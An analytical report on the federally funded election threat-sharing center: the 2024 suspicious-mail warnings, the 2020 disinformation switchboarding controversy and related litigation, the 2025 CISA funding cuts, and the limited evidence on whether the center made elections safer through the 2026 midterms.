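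The offices that received the envelopes made the first reports. Wyoming's office called the police immediately, according to the Sun Journal. Hazardous-materials teams and investigators had to check the powder, and the center's analysts could add little to that work. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service took over the investigation. Bruggeman (2024), in *Suspicious mail containing white powder sent to election offices*, counted at least 16 states that had been sent an envelope, one more than Axios counted in *Suspicious packages mailed to election officials across U.S* (2024). At that point no test had found anything dangerous, and one of the powders was flour.

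Word reached other states the same day. CISA alerted Connecticut on Monday. Must Read Alaska's *Division of Elections was among many around country* reports that Alaska's elections division also learned on Monday that other states had received the envelopes. Later that day the Postal Service told the division that an envelope was on its way to Juneau, and by Tuesday postal workers had intercepted it.

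The election center sent its members a notice about the envelopes. ABC News obtained a copy, and Bruggeman reports one detail from it: at least some of the letters were signed by the "United States Traitor Elimination Army". The return address on Colorado's envelope had a similar name, so a clerk who had read the notice had something specific to look for.

The center's share of the credit is less clear. The Brennan Center's *How the Federal Government Is Undermining Election Security* (2025) says that CISA and the center were responsible for warning election officials. Alaska's elections division thanked the Postal Service, CISA, the FBI and its own staff, but not the center. Connecticut named CISA. Most likely, CISA contacted the state offices while the center spread the news to local ones. That would match CISA (2024), which told election offices that it passed information about cyber incidents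 to the center "for dissemination to the broader election community."

A county clerk who received the notice on Tuesday could tell whoever opened the mail what to look for, leave any matching envelope sealed and call the police. The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service gave much the same advice that evening, urging care with mail from unfamiliar senders. For anything more complicated, the clerk could turn to guidance issued in February by four federal agencies on how to prepare for suspicious mail, identify it and respond to exposure (Election Assistance Commission, 2024).

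Mississippi's office did almost exactly this. It had received a warning and was on high alert when its package came. Staff followed the federal guidelines until the state's homeland security department collected the package for testing. Many offices had also tightened their procedures after the 2023 letters, a source told CNN (2024), so they already had a plan when the warning came.

### Where the chain could break

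Clerks needed no technical training to recognize a return address the center had flagged, but many of its other warnings required some, and small offices often had nobody to act on them. If Albert detected an intruder, CIS could call within five minutes, but someone at the county still had to find the infected computer and disconnect it. Paul Lux, a Florida county elections supervisor who sat on the executive committee, told Governing that many "cyber underserved" jurisdictions could not fight off foreign governments alone.

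In 2023, CISA aimed for only 4,750 of the centers' more than 18,000 combined members to use their threat intelligence services, and for 500 to receive the automatic feed of threat indicators in real time. A smaller obstacle was that officials could enter the situation room only if their office's account holder had granted them a high enough level of access. A busy clerk might not discover that they lacked it until the morning of an election.

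Albert's dependence on signatures was another weak point. CIS says that Albert, an intrusion detection system (IDS), detects "virtually all known threats that have documented IDS signatures." An attacker using a new method, or an old method from a new address, could get past it until somebody noticed the attack another way and CIS wrote a signature. Albert therefore did little for the first victim of a new attack, though it might help later victims a good deal.

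An election office could also lose access to its files because of a mistake in another department, even if the clerk followed all of the election center's advice. In 2024 the center received a report that ransomware, software that locks up files until the victim pays, had hit a county government and affected the county clerk's office, which ran elections there. MS-ISAC's *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024), a paper that five information-sharing centers published that October, describes the case and notes that none of the five had seen a ransomware group claim to target election offices directly.

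Some warnings were too general to be much use. The October paper said that a wide range of attackers were "likely to target election offices, election officials, and voters", and that politically motivated hackers were "highly likely" to step up their efforts. Both statements were reasonable, but a clerk would not know what to do differently after reading them. The same paper also reproduced a real email that asked an election worker to scan a QR code with a phone and "complete the due task" by the next day. The sender wanted to move the worker from a protected office computer to an unmonitored phone, and a clerk could explain that trick to the whole staff in a minute.

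## Why did the election center lose federal support?

The election center lost its federal funding in February and March 2025. By then, its critics objected mainly to its handling of false posts about voting, not to its work on hacking. In 2020 it had collected election officials' reports of such posts, which CISA and others forwarded to social media companies, and many Republicans regarded this as government censorship. CISA gave other reasons for the cut, including savings and duplication, but it kept the review behind its decision private, so how much each reason mattered is partly guesswork.

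### How false posts became the center's business

A false post about an election date can keep someone from voting, just as a hacker can by deleting their registration. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) asked election officials to send it any inaccurate posts they found about their own jurisdictions. Its examples included election dates, mail ballot rules and polling place hours, which election offices know best. But its definition was much wider, covering any inaccurate information with "the potential to undermine the election process".

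According to the Center for Internet Security's *After Action Report* (2021), CISA and two associations of state officials, NASS and the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED), helped develop the reporting process. NASS had voted against the critical infrastructure designation in 2017, but three years later it helped build a channel that ran through a federal agency.

CISA handled the reports through its Countering Foreign Influence Task Force, but most of the posts came from Americans. The Election Integrity Partnership's *Election Official Handbook*, which a coalition of researchers wrote for the 2020 election, told officials that false claims about voting were "overwhelmingly domestically sourced" and that foreign interference seemed to have had little direct impact.

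### One report in October 2020

In October 2020 someone tweeted that Russians were stealing mailboxes. An election official seems to have reported the tweet to CIS, which later copied an official on the replies. CIS logged the report as case 37, and it also became ticket EIP-360 in the Election Integrity Partnership's system. An analyst on CISA's task force then forwarded the report to Twitter and told CIS, "this has been sent to Twitter." CIS added that message to the ticket on October 13. Judicial Watch, a conservative group, sued for the emails and published them in *Records Show Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Agency Worked with Election Integrity Partnership* (2023). The emails do not show what Twitter did next.

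CISA called this practice switchboarding. Brian Scully, who led its work on false information, described it under oath in January 2023. Election officials would send CISA posts they had identified as disinformation aimed at their jurisdictions, and CISA would forward each post to the relevant company. Scully said the purpose was mostly to make companies aware of the posts, and that the companies would decide what to do "based on their policies". The plaintiffs' lawyer asked whether the companies would have left a post alone if nobody had told them about it. Scully replied, "Yeah, I suppose that's true," according to the transcript in the Louisiana Department of Justice's *Supplemental Appendix to Respondents’ Response to Petitioners’ Third Supplemental Memorandum* (2023).

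Not every report took this route. Scully said that most went through CISA early on, but that later it was "more of a mixed bag", according to NTD's *National Security Officials Worked to Flag Election ‘Misinformation’ for Social Media Companies*. On November 4, the day after the election, someone in the Georgia secretary of state's office opened a ticket about a tweet on mail ballots in the state. The ticket went simultaneously to Twitter, Facebook, TikTok, the election center and CISA's task force. Twitter later removed the tweet, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election ‘censorship’ group*.

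The center seems to have logged few cases at first, fewer than 40 by mid-October if CIS numbered them in order.

### The Election Integrity Partnership

Four research groups formed the Election Integrity Partnership on July 26, 2020, 100 days before the election: the social media analysis firm Graphika, the Stanford Internet Observatory, and research centers at the University of Washington and the Atlantic Council, a think tank. *The Long Fuse*, the partnership's final report, explains that they formed it because no federal agency had "a focus on, or authority regarding" false election claims that started inside the United States. The researchers saw this as a gap for private groups to fill.

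Outside partners could open a ticket about a post or a spreading rumor, and an analyst would then assess it. Judicial Watch reports that the groups that could file tickets included the NAACP, Common Cause and the Democratic National Committee, as well as government bodies and the center. The researchers had compared 15 platforms' policies on four kinds of content: false voting procedures, voter intimidation, encouragement of fraud, and misleading claims meant to discredit the results.

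Analysts rejected some reports. On October 7, an analyst told CIS that a post about registration deadlines was not misinformation, because it carried a note saying "as of 9/17" and the deadlines had since moved. The analyst added that the Democratic National Committee could see the ticket too. Closing the ticket was sensible, but Republicans understandably disliked the committee's access.

The partnership and CISA worked closely together. In planning notes that Judicial Watch (2023) obtained, Stanford's researchers consider what to do if they find a disinformation campaign in a state where they have no contacts. CISA would introduce them, "preferably through the ISAC". One person worked for both CISA and Stanford that fall and asked CIS to use the Stanford address because "I am loading off my CISA work as we ramp up EIP!"

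### The critics' case

The First Amendment protects most false statements about politics, so the government could not have ordered Twitter to delete the tweet about mailboxes. Critics argue that it should not be able to get the same result by asking, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat a request as an order. *Consent Decree Marks Final Defeat of 'Orwellian' Biden 'Censorship Regime'* (O'Neil, 2026) reports a claim by Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, that federal officials used the companies' fear of losing Section 230, the law that shields them from lawsuits over what their users post.

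A ticket from September 29, 2020, shows what worried critics. It originated with the election center and concerned a post by someone who said an absentee ballot had arrived for his dead father. One of the partnership's stakeholders flagged the post to Facebook "for removal". The link later stopped working, so either Facebook deleted the post or the user made it private, according to RealClearPolicy's *How the Federal-Private Speech Police Operated in 2020* (2023). Voter rolls are never perfectly up to date, so the story could easily have been true. Even if it was false, it was a citizen's complaint about how the government ran an election, and it was reported by a network of the officials who run elections.

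The Georgia ticket has the same problem. An election office is the best source on its own deadlines, but it has an obvious interest in how people talk about its performance.

In November 2023 the House Judiciary Committee published *The Weaponization of 'Disinformation' Pseudo-experts and Bureaucrats*, along with the ticket data. The committee argued that CISA and a State Department office had worked with Stanford and others to create the partnership in order to censor Americans. That March, John Sauer, a lawyer for the states that sued the Biden administration, had told Congress about a "mass-surveillance and censorship program" in which analysts monitored hundreds of millions of messages and censored millions (Sauer, 2023). His claims were about the partnership's whole operation, and the center's own cases were on a much smaller scale.

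Critics also accused CISA of mission creep. The partnership, a CISA ally, wrote that no federal agency had authority over domestic falsehoods, which made it hard to say what authority CISA had to forward them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The Mechanics of Government Censorship*, from an investigation that Ted Cruz led, concluded that neither CISA nor its parent department could point to a law that allowed the work. Congress had created the agency unanimously in 2018 to protect computer systems and physical infrastructure, but by 2023 it was also advising election officials about "malinformation", which it defined as factual information used out of context to mislead or harm.

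The last complaint was about secrecy. Judicial Watch had to sue for its 63 pages of emails, and the government blacked out much of what it released. In the emails the group quotes, nobody mentions telling the author of a post that officials had reported it. Cruz's committee also accused CISA of stalling the department's inspector general, and the department of withdrawing policies it had told the inspector general were in place.

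### The reply

Defenders of the practice answer that the companies made their own decisions and often said no. For example, one ticket concerned a tweet by President Trump that Scully had also reported to Twitter. Twitter replied that the tweet was "not in violation of our Civic Integrity Policy", which suggests that the company did not feel intimidated by a federal agency's report. However, the planning notes had put candidates' own posts "out of scope", and both the partnership and CISA reported this one anyway.

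The defenders also point out that many reports concerned factual claims. One of the center's cases in October 2020 was a tweet about Wisconsin's registration deadline. The state knows the correct deadline, and a voter who gets it wrong may be unable to vote. Officials and experts told CNN that CISA could help counter such claims without violating the First Amendment. One senior state election official welcomed "another messenger with a different microphone". Stephen Richer, a Republican who helped run elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, and faced violent threats for defending the 2020 result, said the problem went beyond election administration.

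The partnership also said, according to ADN America, that Trump administration lawyers had reviewed and approved its relationship with CISA. The timing is at least consistent with this claim, because Trump was president throughout the 2020 campaign. Cruz's committee nevertheless subtitled its report *How the Biden Administration Converted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency into the Thought Police*.

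The system itself was not secret either. CIS posted its report on the process in February 2021, and the partnership publicly described its tickets a month later. Only the individual reports stayed hidden, and a person would have needed to see them to object.

The defense works well for wrong dates and deadlines. It is much weaker for claims about fraud or incompetence, where the facts are often unclear and the official may be the one under criticism. Those were also the more common kind: 72 percent of the tickets the partnership processed were about attempts to discredit the election. (That figure covers everyone's tickets, and the center's share may have looked different.)

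It is unclear when the center stopped using the reporting process. The Center for Internet Security says it used the process "exclusively in the 2020 election year". Cruz's committee says that CISA handed its switchboarding to nonprofit partners for the 2022 elections. Either way, CISA had stepped back from the practice well before 2025.

### What the Supreme Court decided

Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials and agencies, including CISA, for pressuring companies to suppress lawful posts. Much of the case was about COVID-19. A federal judge in Louisiana, Terry Doughty, ordered the officials to stop, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld part of that order. According to Techdirt's *Supreme Court Sees Through The Nonsense, Rejects Lower Courts’ Rulings*, the appeals court first ruled that CISA had not coerced anyone, then reissued its opinion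 a few weeks later with one paragraph changed to say that CISA had, without explaining why.

On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court threw the case out by six votes to three because the plaintiffs had no standing, which is the right to bring a case. To have standing, a person must show that the defendant caused a specific injury and that a court order would help. Justice Amy Coney Barrett found no "concrete link" between the restrictions on the plaintiffs' posts and what officials had done (Howe, *Justices side with Biden over government’s influence on social media content moderation*).

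The social media companies' own rules made it hard to prove that the government had caused any particular moderation decision. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) explains that the companies had long-standing policies for labeling, demoting and deleting posts, so a company might have removed a particular post without hearing from the government. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Justice Barrett wrote that the Fifth Circuit had "glossed over complexities in the evidence" by attributing every company decision at least partly to the government.

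The Court did not rule on whether CISA had violated the First Amendment, as Free Press, a media advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, acknowledged. The three dissenters, Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought the plaintiffs had a case, but the passage that the Louisiana Attorney General quotes from their dissent is about posts on COVID-19, so we can't infer from it what they thought of a report about mailboxes.

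The lawsuit went back to Louisiana and ended in March 2026 with a settlement. The surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and CISA agreed not to threaten five platforms into suppressing protected speech. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026), the agreement protects only the plaintiffs and lasts ten years, and one group on the plaintiffs' side called its concessions "decorative". The Justice Department (2026) said the settlement would spare everyone further litigation. By then the administration largely agreed with the plaintiffs, so the settlement is poor evidence of how a court would have ruled. The agreement bans threats, and an agency that forwards a report and leaves the decision to the company may not be making a threat.

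### The cuts of 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14149, *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship*, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. In early February, CISA placed on leave 17 employees who had worked with election officials, pending a review of its election work.

State officials noticed the change before anyone explained it. In mid-February CISA pulled out of a tour of two counties in northern Arizona, and its staff then stopped communicating. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, complained to Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem of "complete radio silence" from everyone at CISA except one designated contact. By March the agency had missed tours in eight of the state's 15 counties, according to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025).

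On March 3 CISA emailed the leaders of NASS and NASED, confirming what their members had read in the news. The next day it wrote to Joseph Morelle, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees federal elections. In that letter, CISA (2025) said it had finished an initial review, under Trump's order, of its election work, with a focus on false information, and was "taking appropriate actions" against employees who had taken part in that work. It said it had also paused all its other election-specific work during a second, wider review of funding, services and jobs.

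The letter then said that CISA had ended funding for "several activities" that supported the center, because the work "no longer effectuates Department priorities". CIS could keep running the center with other money. CISA would still give election offices the security assessments and practice exercises it offered to every kind of critical infrastructure, and would still help them recover from an attack.

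CIS announced on its website that it no longer supported the center because the funding had ended. CyberScoop reported that CISA had finished the second review by March 7, and a CISA spokesperson told Votebeat there were no plans to publish it.

The cut of about $10 million a year covered both the election center and the Multi-State center (MS-ISAC), and CISA did not break the figure down. The money had paid for work with members, threat intelligence and help after attacks. MS-ISAC kept operating on its remaining federal money and began charging for membership on June 23. CISA let its agreement with MS-ISAC expire on September 30 and said it would instead support state and local governments directly with grants, free tools and advice.

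### Was the center redundant?

A CISA spokesperson told Route Fifty that the agency already offered the services it was cutting, and that ending them would "eliminate redundancies". The claim had some merit, since CISA scanned election offices' systems for free and helped after attacks. Taxpayers had been funding both a federal agency and a nonprofit to do similar work for many of the same offices.

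Rita Reynolds, chief information officer at the National Association of Counties, didn't mind the overlap. She said counties deliberately use several layers of defense so that one tool may catch what another misses. This is a reasonable approach to security, but it could justify almost any duplicate service, and someone still has to decide how many layers are worth the money.

The claim that the center was redundant is weakest for information sharing among counties. CISA could warn a county about a threat, but the center also let counties tell each other what they were seeing, across state lines and without naming the source. Tim Harper, who studies elections at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said that nothing else did this and that somebody would have to build a replacement from scratch. CISA also told election offices to rely on its own services in the same weeks that it paused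 its election work and, according to press reports, dismissed about 130 employees.

Harper doubted the savings too, calling the cut "cost shifting". Steve Hobbs, Washington's secretary of state, expected the state to pay "three times as much" to protect local networks if the federal money stopped. Reynolds said local governments could also have trouble with their insurance, because insurers require certain defenses and some counties had relied on MS-ISAC to provide them. These estimates come from people who wanted the money restored. Still, many small counties could not replace the services at the price the federal government had been paying.

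### Speech, savings or the 2020 result

CISA's letter to Morelle is the best evidence that the speech dispute mattered. It opens with the review of work on false information and the action against staff before turning to the center. But it does not say that the center lost its funding because of the false posts. CISA would probably have used the phrase "no longer effectuates Department priorities" whatever its reason, because the wording closely follows the federal grant rules, which let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities.

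Ending the center makes more sense as a punishment, or as a precaution by officials who no longer trusted CISA with elections, than as a way to stop just switchboarding. The cut came years too late for that, and CISA could have banned the practice while still paying for the network sensors and threat alerts.

Cost-cutting better explains other parts of what happened. CISA was shrinking generally, and Congress had already ordered reductions at the two centers before Trump returned to office. MS-ISAC had also lost all its federal funding by October, though hardly anyone had accused it of censorship. But cost-cutting does not explain why CISA put election staff on leave first or paused election work in particular.

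Trump's grievance over the 2020 election may also have contributed. On November 12, 2020, leaders of the election council that federal and state officials had set up in 2017 joined CISA and the election industry in calling the 2020 election "the most secure in American history". Trump, who said the election was stolen, fired CISA's director, Christopher Krebs, five days later. In April 2025, a month after the cuts, Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs and of CISA's conduct. The order shows that he still held the grievance, but not whether the grievance led to the cuts.

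This grievance is hard to separate from the one about speech. Most of the partnership's tickets concerned attempts to discredit the election, and the partnership named Trump and his family among the main repeat spreaders of false claims. Someone who believes the election was stolen will see those tickets as an effort to suppress the truth.

The dispute over speech and the 2020 election probably made election work the first target for cuts, and general cost-cutting probably led to most of the later ones. Nobody outside the government can test this properly without the second review, which covered the funding and which CISA has not released. Even that review might not settle the question if the officials who made the decision wrote down only the reasons that were easiest to defend.

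The dispute continued after the center closed. That fall, it helped delay the Senate's renewal of the 2015 sharing law. Cruz's committee has since applied the same argument to AI. It wants Congress to pass speech safeguards before considering any new federal AI regulation. These would prevent bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, from restricting speech "in the name of addressing so-called harms".

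## Did the election center make elections safer?

The election center probably made elections a little safer, though the evidence that it prevented break-ins is thin. There are good figures on how busy the center was, fair ones on whether election officials wanted such help, and a few cases in which an office acted on a warning. There is no comparison between offices that had the center's help and similar offices that did not. The loss of federal money in 2025 might have made one possible, but too much else changed at the same time, and the center never entirely disappeared.

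### Members, sensors and blocked connections

The center's local membership, the easiest thing to count, grew from 1,384 in 2018 to 2,267 by November 2019, according to GAO. The country has about 10,300 local election jurisdictions, so 22 percent had joined after almost two years, even though the service was free and joining only required ticking a box. Even if the center later reached CISA's 2023 target of 3,900 members, more than 60 percent of local offices stayed out. Membership figures also don't distinguish offices that never opened an alert from those that blocked every address they heard about.

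The 2018 claim that Albert sensors covered about 90 percent of voters depended mostly on state-level sensors, which do help protect every voter's record. But fewer than 1 percent of local jurisdictions had their own sensor, so most of the county networks where clerks open email were not covered.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) reported that its domain-blocking service stopped 138,782 attempts to connect to harmful sites on Election Day 2024. Nearly 60,000 were attempts to reach known malware sites, and more than 21,000 were phishing attempts. Nearly 30,000 involved command-and-control servers, which attackers use to send orders to machines they have already infected. A healthy computer has little reason to contact such a server, so the filter worked, but some of the networks behind it had probably already been breached. CIS did not say how many machines made the attempts, and one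 infected machine can try the same address thousands of times a day. All these figures measure activity, and there is no sound way to convert them into a number of prevented break-ins.

### Warnings that somebody used

In 2024 the cybersecurity director for Maine's secretary of state received warnings about harmful websites in time to block them before they could reach the state's election-related systems, according to Governing. This is better evidence than any of the totals, because it connects a warning to a person who acted on it. It still doesn't establish that the warnings prevented an attack, since the sites might never have attacked Maine, or Maine's other defenses might have stopped them.

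After the 2024 election, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) called it the most cyber-secure to date. CIS said that none of the threats had succeeded, and credited its sensors, its blocking service and election officials' preparation. Two weeks later, its analysts wrote, more cautiously, that they had received no reports of successful compromises. The second statement is more reliable, because members reported voluntarily, many offices were not members, and offices could not report intrusions they had not noticed.

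In its September 2026 election security plan, CISA wrote that attackers had tried to breach voter registration databases in all 50 states and had confirmed success in at least 20 over the last decade (Coker, 2026, *CISA Unveils Election Security Plan Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). Russian attackers mostly just scanned systems in 2016, so some of those breaches probably happened while the center was running.

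A rise in confirmed breaches would not by itself mean the center had failed, because better monitoring finds more break-ins even as security improves. Knowing when each breach happened and how long the intruder went unnoticed would help interpret the count. In Illinois in 2016, the intruder went unnoticed for almost three weeks.

### What election officials said

Officials in all eight states that GAO interviewed for its 2020 audit spoke positively about the information they received from the election center. GAO chose the states for variety in geography and in how they run elections. But it approached only three local jurisdictions, each the largest in its state, so the audit includes almost nothing from the small offices that most needed a shared security team.

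The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that has criticized the cuts, surveyed many more people. For its *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025), it emailed 8,491 local officials between April 15 and May 17, 2025, and 858 answered. Of those, 61 percent were concerned about cuts to CISA's services, and 80 percent wanted CISA to provide at least as much support as in 2024, the latter according to Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025).

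The next survey ran from January 27 to February 26, 2026, and drew 834 responses from 8,760 invitations. The Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026) found that satisfaction with federal support had fallen from 52 percent in 2024 to 45 percent. Three-quarters of officials said their state or local government had given them nothing extra to address the federal cuts. Only 6 percent thought the state and local response had fully made up for the loss, according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (2026), which the Brennan Center's vice president prepared for a forum of House Democrats.

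Both surveys had a margin of error of 3 percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error. About nine in ten of the people invited did not reply, and those who worry about security may have been more likely to respond. Weighting the answers by region and office size, as the Brennan Center did, cannot correct for that. The questions were also about CISA or federal support in general, so a clerk who regretted losing CISA's security checks but had never heard of the center could have given the same answers as one of its most enthusiastic members. The surveys are therefore decent evidence that officials wanted help, but weak evidence about what the center's help achieved.

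In 2025, about one official in seven said they felt not at all prepared for a bomb threat, and about one in five said the same about swatting, a hoax emergency call that sends armed police to an address. The center had worked with members on both threats before the 2024 election, but that work evidently had not reached everyone.

### What the auditors examined

Federal auditors don't need to recruit members, so their reports are more independent than the center's own. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG, 2019) found that the department was giving election officials more help and better information, but staff shortages, slow security clearances and states' long-standing mistrust of the federal government hindered the work.

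GAO's audit a year later drew on two reviews of the 2018 elections and listed further problems. CISA staff in the election operations rooms could not open social media sites, which made it harder to follow events. Field staff could provide few services quickly on Election Day. It was also unclear what CISA could do if an attack exhausted a state's own resources.

In October 2020, DHS OIG (2020) asked CISA to revise its plans, share information better and carry out assessments on time. The inspector general credited the agency with better coordination but, as MeriTalk reported, found much work left to do, particularly on physical security. CISA's director called the report "poorly timed" and its conclusions misleading, according to CyberScoop. In a later audit, the same office generally praised CISA for protecting election systems and supporting state and local officials, CyberScoop reported.

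The audits describe an agency that got better at a new job, but they are mainly about CISA and only partly about the center it funded. GAO set out to describe the department's help, gather officials' opinions of it, and check the planning for 2020. The inspector general examined coordination. Neither task required counting break-ins, and an agency could do well on both while the number of break-ins stayed the same.

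Evidence from other sectors doesn't fill the gap. The complaints GAO gathered in 2023 about late or unusable warnings concern the quality of the warnings and don't measure outcomes. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) addresses planning, faulting CISA for having no final plan for its automated exchange of threat indicators once the 2015 sharing law expired.

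A study of breaches in any sector would also face two problems. Companies that join a center tend to be large and careful already, so a low breach rate among members may only reflect who joins. And a member that counts on warnings from others may spend less on its own defenses, which could offset some of the benefit.

### Small offices and missing sensors

Few small offices took up CISA's own free services when doing so required any effort. GAO published the number of states and local election jurisdictions that received each service in 2018 and 2019. The last column compares the local figure with the roughly 10,300 jurisdictions in the country.

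| CISA service | States | Local jurisdictions | Share of local jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous scans for known weaknesses | 40 | 161 | 1.6% |
| Assessments of network security | 26 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Remote testing of systems open to the internet | 4 | 44 | 0.4% |
| Tests of susceptibility to malicious emails | 10 | 5 | under 0.1% |
| Educational posters | 19 | 1,202 | 12% |

A poster was by far the most popular local service. Uptake improved later. According to Norden's statement, CISA conducted more than 700 cybersecurity assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024, but these reached at most about 7 percent of the jurisdictions.

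Some counties in Washington State removed their Albert sensors, but too few did so to show whether the sensors mattered, and those counties probably differ from their neighbors in other ways. A county without a sensor is also less likely to notice an intruder, so a lack of reported break-ins afterward would not show whether the sensor had been useful.

Other counties wanted to keep theirs but weren't sure they could. After the 2025 cut, Scott McDonell, the clerk of Dane County, Wisconsin, told CyberScoop he did not know what would happen to his.

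### Who paid after 2025

By December 2025, about half the states and 3,000 local organizations had signed up for some form of paid membership in CIS's centers, the nonprofit's chief executive, John Gilligan, told Governing. Paul Lux, the Florida elections supervisor who chaired the election center's committee, put the number of election offices that had joined at 500, about 5 percent of local jurisdictions. Washington and Kentucky were among the states that dropped out of the Multi-State center. Lux said that for some small offices even an extra $1,000 was "nearly impossible" to find.

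The figure of 500 probably understates how many offices had access. A state can buy a single membership that covers every public body within its borders, and at least 13 had done so by April 2026, most recently Vermont. CIS also kept serving governments that had not paid. "We have not turned anything off," Gilligan said. After the cut, CyberScoop reported that most states could no longer legally accept the center's services because it had lost its federal designation. But half the states had signed up for something by the end of the year, so that obstacle seems to have been smaller than it first looked, or states found a way around it.

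The clearest loss was the live situation room, where members could ask each other questions while voting was under way. CISA abandoned the one it had operated on Election Day, Lux told Bloomberg Government's *US Elections Face Security Test as DHS Cuts Local Support* (2025), and the center could not run its own without the department's platform. When Maine held a referendum in November 2025, its officials for the first time had no national room to join. Members could still receive warnings, because the center sent written updates every two hours and CIS continued to produce threat assessments. *'Highly volatile' threat landscape for November elections, new assessment finds* (Katersky, Pezenik and Margolin, 2025) described one from that month about political violence.

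States replaced some of what they had lost. Minnesota's secretary of state, Steve Simon, expected to spend roughly $250,000 on private penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a system and explain how they did it. CISA used to provide such tests, so this cost is better evidence of the agency's value than of the center's. Former CISA staff helped start the Election Security Exchange, which sends election officials threat analysis in plain language. Georgia's emergency management agency scans election offices' systems.

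Trust was harder to replace. In June 2025 hackers got into the Arizona secretary of state's portal for political candidates and replaced the candidates' photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Adrian Fontes, the secretary of state, delayed telling CISA because his office had "lost confidence" that the agency would work with it in good faith. The hackers had also aimed at other targets, according to local reporting that Norden cites, so an early report might have helped someone else. This is the best single piece of evidence that the withdrawal did damage, and the damage was to reporting, which could suffer even if nobody lost a sensor.

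### Forty days before the midterms

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin promised an election security plan by mid-August 2026. Landers and Adams (2026) reported for PBS that state officials joined a security call with CISA that month, 85 days before the vote. The plan came out on September 24, 40 days before the vote. The 13-page plan listed free services such as penetration tests, scans and packaged exercises, but did not mention the election center.

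Several secretaries of state told the Associated Press that live exercises and penetration tests had not been available in the run-up to the midterms, although the federal cyber agency's midterm plan described the department's support for election officials as consistent. "For them to come in five weeks before the election, yeah, nice effort," said Nevada's Cisco Aguilar in Fortune's *Federal cyber agency unveils midterm plan with 40 days to go* (2026). Aguilar and the other secretaries the article names are Democrats, which may have influenced their complaint. Even so, an office that learns of a weakness in October has little time to fix it before voting starts.

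*Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Arizona still planned to accept federal help on Election Day. It also reports officials' warnings that staff cuts had left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

In 2024 CISA ran an election-day war room, online and in person, to trade information with state and local officials, and briefed reporters every few hours. In 2026 the agency would be "largely absent", according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026). CNN's reporters, who spoke to nearly a dozen election security experts, found that the channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016, and that Russia, China and Iran were making familiar efforts to influence voters. Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign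 Threats* (2026) quotes their findings.

### November 3, 2026

Voting went smoothly. Floods and storms closed a handful of polling places. Officials made administrative mistakes in Milwaukee and in Leavenworth County, Kansas, and a programming error disrupted the count across Westchester County, New York. Huseman (2026) called the problems sporadic and manageable in *After months of anxiety over Trump administration's tactics, voting runs smoothly*.

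One election office reported failed attempts to hack its online services, and nobody had reported a foreign influence operation by 9:30 that night, according to Nextgov's *Election office reports failed attempts to hack its online services* (2026). There was also a bomb threat in Ohio. Ordinary glitches fed false claims of fraud, according to Nextgov's *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (2026).

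Most of these problems were outside the center's job. Threat alerts would not have prevented the floods or corrected the program in Westchester. A national room where officials could quickly explain a glitch to one another, and then to reporters, might have helped with the false claims. That part of the old system had also caused the most political trouble.

### Why a quiet day settles so little

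The lack of a disaster after the federal government withdrew doesn't show whether the center was needed, because outcomes were also good earlier. Nobody found altered votes in 2016, before the center existed, and CIS received no reports of a successful compromise in 2024, when the center was at full strength.

The withdrawal was also only partial. In 2026, some offices still had CIS's services, along with paper ballots, trained staff and habits from seven years of federal help. These protections weaken slowly as people leave and equipment ages, so the first midterm after a cut is early to look for harm. Attackers also may not have tried very hard this time.

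An election day can also run smoothly without being secure. Federal officials did not tell the states the extent of the 2016 scanning until 2017, and if an intruder copied a voter list in November 2026, officials might not find out for months.

A bad election would have been nearly as hard to interpret, because the government also disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence and the intelligence agencies' center for the same problem. KVIA reported that the joint election group of the National Security Agency and Cyber Command was still dormant in April 2026. If hackers had taken down a dozen election websites, the loss of the election center would have been one of several possible causes.

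People have offered other explanations for the calm. One is advance preparation, according to the title of Verified Voting's *Election Integrity Expert Credits Advance Election Preparation Safeguards for Smooth Midterm Elections* (2026). Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump's midterm threats never fully materialized*, considers whether the administration did not interfere because of the courts, officials' preparations or a defeat too large to challenge. But a court order or a wide margin could explain why the administration did not interfere without explaining why hackers did not succeed.

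### A comparison that would tell more

The switch to paid membership offers a better test than any single election. Researchers could match counties in the 13 or more states that bought statewide membership with counties of similar size and budget in states that did not, and follow both groups from before 2025 to some years after. If the center helped, the counties that lost access should do worse over time than those that kept it. The figures from before 2025 matter because the states that paid may also be the ones that care more about security. But until CIS stops serving those who don't pay, the two groups may be getting much the same help.

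Break-ins are too rare to be a good measure of whether the center made elections safer. Suppose, for illustration, that one office in a hundred suffers a serious break-in each year and that the center halves the risk for its members. We would then expect two or three break-ins a year among 500 members and five among 500 similar non-members, a difference that could easily be due to luck. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect in one year, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a study would need roughly 4,700 offices in each group, or nearly every election office in the country across the two groups.

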